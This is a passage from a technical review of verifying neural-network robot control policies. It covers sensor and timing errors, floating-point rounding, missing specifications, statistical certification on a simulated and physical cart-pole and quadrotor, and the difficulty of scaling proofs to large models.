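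| Boat guard, 2025 | 15 distance readings among its inputs | Probability bound near recorded collisions | Speeds followed exactly | Three policies on a Turtlebot, with and without the guard | Collisions fell from 24.9% of runs to none |
| Docking spacecraft, 2024 | 2 layers of 20 | Docks and keeps to the speed limit | Linear orbital equations, exact thrust | None | Proof up to 11 m from the dock |
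| VIA on a Jackal, 2026 | Layers of 26 | Range of speeds for sensor errors up to 0.01 | Instant response to commands | 500 runs of the VIA policy | 8% collided, against 1.7% in simulation |

### Which policies reached a real machine

Five of these ten studies ran a policy on a physical robot, and each chose its policies differently. Amir and colleagues reported runs of policies that had failed the check, but no runs of the two that passed. The underwater vehicle started only from positions for which a safety proof had been completed. Ivanov and colleagues drove both verified and unverified racing-car policies, but "unverified" meant that the computation had not finished, so none of their policies had a proven fault. The boat study compared the same three policies with and without the guard, which isolates the guard's effect but does not test a proof. The VIA study ran no policy that had scored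 badly in its check.

None of these studies ran policies with a proof and policies with a known violation over the same course, which would show whether a proof predicts safe behaviour. If policies with a violation crashed in 8 percent of runs and those with a proof in 1 percent, about 130 runs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. VIA's 500 runs suggest that this is practical for a small wheeled robot. For an arm or an underwater vehicle, the crashes would be the main expense.

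### Sensors that return wrong readings

Shiny surfaces that made lidar beams disappear caused most of the racing car's trouble. Ivanov and colleagues had already removed other sensor faults by discarding data. Their lidar gave unreliable distances beyond 5 m, so the model and the policy treat 5 m as the maximum. A hardware problem affected the outermost beams, so they used only the beams within 115° of straight ahead, although the sensor covers 135° on each side. Discarding data makes the model more accurate without making verification harder, but it limits the car's warning of what is ahead to about two seconds at 2.4 metres per second.

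The remaining beams had small errors, mostly within 5 cm when the car was parked, which the proof could include as a range around each predicted reading. Ivanov and colleagues did not include this range, and the tool probably could not have handled it. Their proofs finished only after they had cut the car's starting range into slices of 0.5 cm or less, and an error of 5 cm either way would give each beam its own 10 cm range of possible readings.

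The error is also hard to measure. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the larger deviations to mistakes in measuring the parked car's heading. Beams that meet a wall at a shallow angle are so sensitive to heading that checking the model to within 5 cm on such a beam could require knowing the heading to about a tenth of a degree.

### Movements that fall short

The Turtlebot's motors accept forward and turning speeds, so software converts the policy's choice of a 5 cm step or a 30° turn into a speed held for some time. If a wheel slips, the step is shorter or longer than 5 cm. For the collision properties, a slightly higher forward limit is enough to allow for this.

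A small error matters much more for the loop properties. Suppose every turn is 29° instead of 30°. After 12 turns the robot is 12° short of a full circle, and it faces its original direction again only after 360 turns. In between, its beams point at places that no query covered. A loop that the verifier found may therefore not repeat on the real robot, and a robot proven never to loop might still get stuck.

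Adding the error to the query would mean giving up the sliding window. A beam that misses its neighbour's old direction by 1° can hit a different object, so the old reading puts no useful limit on the new one. A 12-step query would then have 84 independent lidar readings instead of 12, and the verifier would return many sequences of readings that no room could produce. A much simpler way to handle endless circling would be a few lines of code that force a different manoeuvre after 13 turns in a row, and a similar rule could handle alternation.

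Ivanov and colleagues set the slip angle to zero in their model of the racing car. They describe the angle as fairly small at low speeds, but their formula gives 7.6° at full steering lock. The effect is milder than it may appear, because the simplified equations are exact for a point midway between the rear wheels, 22.5 cm behind the car's centre of mass. The proof can be read as a proof about that point, provided the lidar equations and the clearance also refer to it.

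The bicycle model leaves out tyre slip and tyre forces. That was reasonable here because the model tracks the car well below about 5 metres per second, and the car drove at 2.4. But the same car can reach 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second), where the model would no longer hold. A model with tyre forces would need more state variables and nonlinear terms, adding to the analysis of the car and its lidar, which already took 80 to 90 percent of the computing time.

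### The time between reading and acting

In the racing-car proof, the new steering angle takes effect at the instant of the scan. A real car needs time to read the lidar, run the network and turn the wheels. Ivanov and colleagues give no figure for this delay. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, for example, the car would travel 12 cm before responding and, at full lock, turn another 4°. Both are large in a hallway 1.5 m wide.

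A known, constant delay is fairly simple to include. The equations use the old steering angle for the first 50 milliseconds of each step and the new one for the remaining 50. This adds one variable, the previous command, to the state the tool must track. A delay that varies from step to step is harder to include, because each decision starts from a range of times as well as positions, and the extra uncertainty accumulates over 70 decisions.

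If the Turtlebot stops before each scan and stays still until it has chosen its next step, a computing delay only makes the journey longer, as long as nothing around the robot moves. Near people, the safety distance has to allow for the delay. Thumm and Althoff's shield for a robot arm assumes that a person moves at up to 2 metres per second, so each 50 milliseconds of delay in locating the person adds 10 cm to the clearance the arm needs.

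VIA's check does not account for delay. Delay may explain part of the physical robot's higher collision rate, but He and colleagues do not separate its effect from that of sensor noise.

### The verified network and the software on the robot

A verifier analyzes a file of weights, while the robot runs a program that prepares the inputs, evaluates the network and sends a command. The Turtlebot's lidar covers a full circle out to 3.5 m, but its network takes seven numbers between 0 and 1, so the program has to select the beams, cap the distances at 1 m and order them from left to right. If it reversed the order, the robot would misjudge which side an obstacle was on, but all six properties of the network would still be true.

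A driver that returns 0 for a beam without an echo would cause a similar failure, since 0 is below the smallest reading that any precondition allows.

The proof can include simple preprocessing steps exactly. Capping a distance *d* at 1 m equals computing 1 − ReLU(1 − *d*), so seven extra ReLU units let the designer state the property in terms of raw lidar distances. The reversed order would then show up as a violation, because the property would refer to the beam that physically points left. For a robot with nine inputs, this adds almost no computation. Camera images are resized and colour-corrected before they reach a policy, and those steps are harder to write into a query.

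Rounding is the best-studied difference between the verified network and the running one. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers certified by the complete verifier MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to being misclassified, and then applied tiny random changes until the deployed code misclassified it. They repeated this with several implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs, each of which rounds differently, and found misclassified images that the verifier had ruled out.

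In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which can't store 2²⁴ + 1. A network can use such sums to detect its environment and change its output accordingly, and every verifier they tested missed this.

For a small policy trained by the people who deploy it, the danger is much smaller than these attacks suggest. Single-precision arithmetic rounds each operation by at most about six parts in 100 million. The Turtlebot network computes each score through three successive weighted sums, with 10, 17 and 17 terms. The total error is therefore at most about three millionths of the score that the network would give if all its weights were positive. If that score were 1,000, the error would stay below 0.003. To allow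 for errors in both scores, the designer can require "forward" to trail another action by 0.006, which changes one constant in the query.

This limit applies to any order of addition, so it would also expose a hidden switch like the one Szász and colleagues built, which relies on very large numbers that cancel. Amir and colleagues' slack margins work in the opposite direction and leave room for violations.

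Other remedies change the arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which store weights and values in a few discrete levels and avoid floating-point error. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Another option is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests whether general software verifiers can handle a neural network's floating-point code, which earlier work had suggested they could not. It also notes that the common file formats for exchanging networks leave out details such as the number type, so the file a verifier reads doesn't fully determine what the robot computes.

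### Requirements that nobody wrote

Even with a perfect model, a proof would cover only the properties that the designers stated. Shoukry's poster describes a lack of widely accepted, precise specifications for correct behaviour, and the robots in the table are examples. The surgical arm stayed within its workspace but sometimes grasped the tissue where doing so exposed almost none of the tumour. The racing car's property sets a distance to the walls but does not require the car to leave the hallway in a state from which it can take the next turn.

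The rules a designer can write also depend on what the robot can do. *ROVER* (2025) checks policies against rules about behaviour over time while treating the network as a black box. Its navigation example is a TurtleBot3 with 24 lidar points and five turning speeds. This robot always moves forward at the same speed, so it cannot follow the Turtlebot rule "do not drive forward when an obstacle is close". An equivalent rule has to specify which turns are unacceptable for which scans, or constrain the path over the next few seconds.

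Adding a single-step property is cheap once someone has thought of it, but no verifier can report that a property is missing.

### Adding measured error to a proof

Designers can also measure how far the robot departs from the model and prove the property for every departure up to that size. Ivanov and colleagues note that standard model validation methods could provide worst-case error bounds for the car's motion, but they did not include any. In the nearest examples, Waite and colleagues learned a model of missing beams, and Geng and colleagues put statistical bounds on a state estimate. Both groups measured errors in sensing and left the equations of motion unchanged.

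How much a measured error weakens a proof depends on whether the policy corrects its mistakes. If a robot halves its sideways offset at each step, but measurements show that each step can also push it up to 1 cm off course, its offset can never grow beyond 2 cm. At 2 cm, the correction removes 1 cm and the error adds at most 1 cm. A robot that doesn't correct sideways errors could be 70 cm off course, nearly half the width of the hallway, after the racing car's 70 decisions.

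Errors recorded while one policy drives cover only the places and speeds that it visits. A new policy that takes corners closer to the wall may meet reflections and tyre loads missing from the recordings, so someone has to measure again after retraining. Marzari and colleagues list as open the underlying question of whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy and its surroundings together, or to a whole set of possible surroundings, and how to compute a guarantee of the last kind in reasonable time.

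### Replacing the proof with sampled runs

Statistical verification bounds the probability of failure but does not guarantee safety in every case. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (August 2026) apply it to whole simulated robot runs in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*.

A scenario consists of a starting state, drawn at random from a region, and a random sequence of disturbances. The program simulates the robot and records a violation if it breaks any safety limit or earns less reward than promised. If more than 1 percent of scenarios led to a violation, the chance of 459 runs without one would be below 1 percent, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.0099. After 459 such runs, the designer can therefore claim with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of scenarios cause a violation. The calculation uses only the outcomes, so it works for a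 network of any size and does not require equations that a solver can handle.

The bound is loose by the standards of safety engineering. A robot that fails in 1 percent of runs has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in 100 runs. Reducing the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 runs without a failure, which is easy in a fast simulator but impractical on a physical robot.

Curcio and colleagues combine this test with training. They start from a small region in which a conventional linear controller is provably safe for a linear model of the robot. An evolution strategy then trains the network by making random changes to its weights and moving towards the changes that worked. When the statistical test finds a violation, the program adds that scenario to the training set and tries again. When the test passes, the program enlarges the region along one axis and repeats the process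 until it can't enlarge the region along any axis.

They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole, with a state described by four numbers, and on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors and a state described by twelve. The table gives the estimated probability of a safety violation in simulation. The comparison methods all build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

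| Method | Cart-pole, initial region | Cart-pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curcio and colleagues, both versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with Lyapunov-based reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with constraint penalty | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

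The zeros mean that no sampled run broke a limit, which supports a claim of "at most 1 percent". The enlarged regions are 6.14 times the initial one for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximize, both regions grew by an average of about 57 percent along each axis, and the quadrotor's number is larger because it has twelve axes.

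The new method used 1,000 processor cores for 2.5 hours on the cart-pole and 14.3 hours on the quadrotor, while the SAC methods it was compared with used one fast core for about 4 and 10 hours, respectively. Part of the new method's advantage may come from the extra computing and from training on the scenarios that had caused failures.

Repeated testing weakens the stated confidence. The program restarts the test from scratch after each failure, and every attempt gives a bad policy up to a 1 percent chance of passing by luck. With 20 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes could reach 18 percent. The paper describes no correction for this, although dividing the permitted error among 20 attempts would raise the required number of clean runs only from 459 to 757.

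### From the simulator to the cart and the drone

Curcio and colleagues then ran the linear controller and two versions of their policy, one of them trained with noise in its measurements and commands, on a physical cart-pole and a physical quadrotor. In simulation, the two versions performed almost identically on the cart-pole, with no violations and guaranteed rewards of 447.8 and 445.2 in the enlarged region. On the real cart-pole, the version trained with noise settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the other needed 14 to 19 seconds of a 20-second run, a difference the statistical certificate had not shown.

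Both versions also flew the quadrotor between waypoints while a powerful fan blew on it, a test that the linear controller failed. The fan was not among the simulated disturbances, so the certificate does not cover these flights. They are ordinary experimental evidence that the policies tolerate some disturbances absent from training.

Only certified policies ran on hardware, so the experiments don't show whether the SAC policies would have failed there. The closest comparison uses policies from the first stage of training. These policies had passed the statistical test for the small region. The first-stage cart-pole policy trained without noise failed to stabilize the pole. In a more realistic simulator supplied by the drone's manufacturer, neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course.

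A policy can therefore pass in one simulator and crash in another. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for moving to the real world. They may be right, but the first-stage policies had also trained for less time, and the tests may have taken them outside the small region where they had passed.

The 459-run calculation works equally well with physical runs, so it doesn't have to depend on the simulator. For the racing car, 459 runs of seven seconds would take under an hour of driving, plus the time to reset the car. VIA's 500 physical runs already give a usable estimate of this kind. They included 40 collisions, which puts the true collision rate in that laboratory at about 6 to 11 percent. Model error can't affect that estimate, but the figure applies only to that room and the way the researchers chose the starts and goals, and it has to be measured again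 for every new policy.

### Networks of 32 units and networks of billions of weights

The Turtlebot's policy has 483 trainable parameters, and the largest racing-car policies with a finished proof have about 19,500. OpenVLA, an openly released model from 2024 that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions, has about 7 billion, roughly 360,000 times as many as the largest of those racing-car policies. Manganaris and colleagues describe such general models as the basis for household and medical robots, and argue that the growth in complexity that made them capable also limits confidence in them.

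Current verifiers can handle larger networks than those in the robot studies, but mostly for one decision and without a model of the robot. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as sound and, with enough splitting, complete for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. For transformers, the architecture behind most large models, they list it as sound only and not ready for learned policies. Attention, the operation by which a transformer weighs parts of its input, lacks the piecewise-linear structure that complete verifiers rely on. The survey's speed comparison uses fully connected ReLU policies for aircraft tasks, pole balancing and a simulated moon landing.

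Verifying whole drives is harder still. Verisig, the tool used on the racing car, had handled networks with about 100 units per layer and a dozen layers on systems with few inputs. When the network took the car's lidar scans as input, Verisig could handle only two layers, and most runs with more than 21 beams did not finish. Ivanov and colleagues also avoided convolutional networks, which are better suited to large scans, because Verisig would have had to convert each convolutional layer into a much larger fully connected one.

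Some of the best robot controllers are small, though. Swift, the drone system that beat human racing champions in 2022, chose its commands with a network that had two hidden layers of 128 units, the same as the larger racing-car policies. The network could be small because other software turned camera images and motion-sensor data into an estimate of the drone's position and speed. This supports the view that verified policies are useful as components. A large model could interpret a request and pick a destination, and a small policy with a proof could drive there.

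The proofs of the Turtlebot's collision properties would still hold if a large model set the target instead of a person, because the properties cover every target direction and nearly every target distance. Thumm and Althoff's shield allows a network of any size to propose the motion itself.

The opposite view is that these results don't carry over to the physical robot, because the difficult part of the problem has moved into the component without a proof. A small policy that receives a position estimate is only as safe as that estimate, which comes from a network that nobody can verify over all images. The small tasks were also chosen or reshaped to be verifiable, and most of the trained candidates still failed.

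Both views seem right about different risks. A verified component can rule out a specific bad action for every input in the region the proof covers, which is useful if the action is dangerous and the inputs are measured directly, as joint angles are. It doesn't protect against a large model that picks a destination at the bottom of a staircase. The Turtlebot's lidar scans at one height and doesn't detect the drop, so a policy that satisfied all six properties could drive over the edge.
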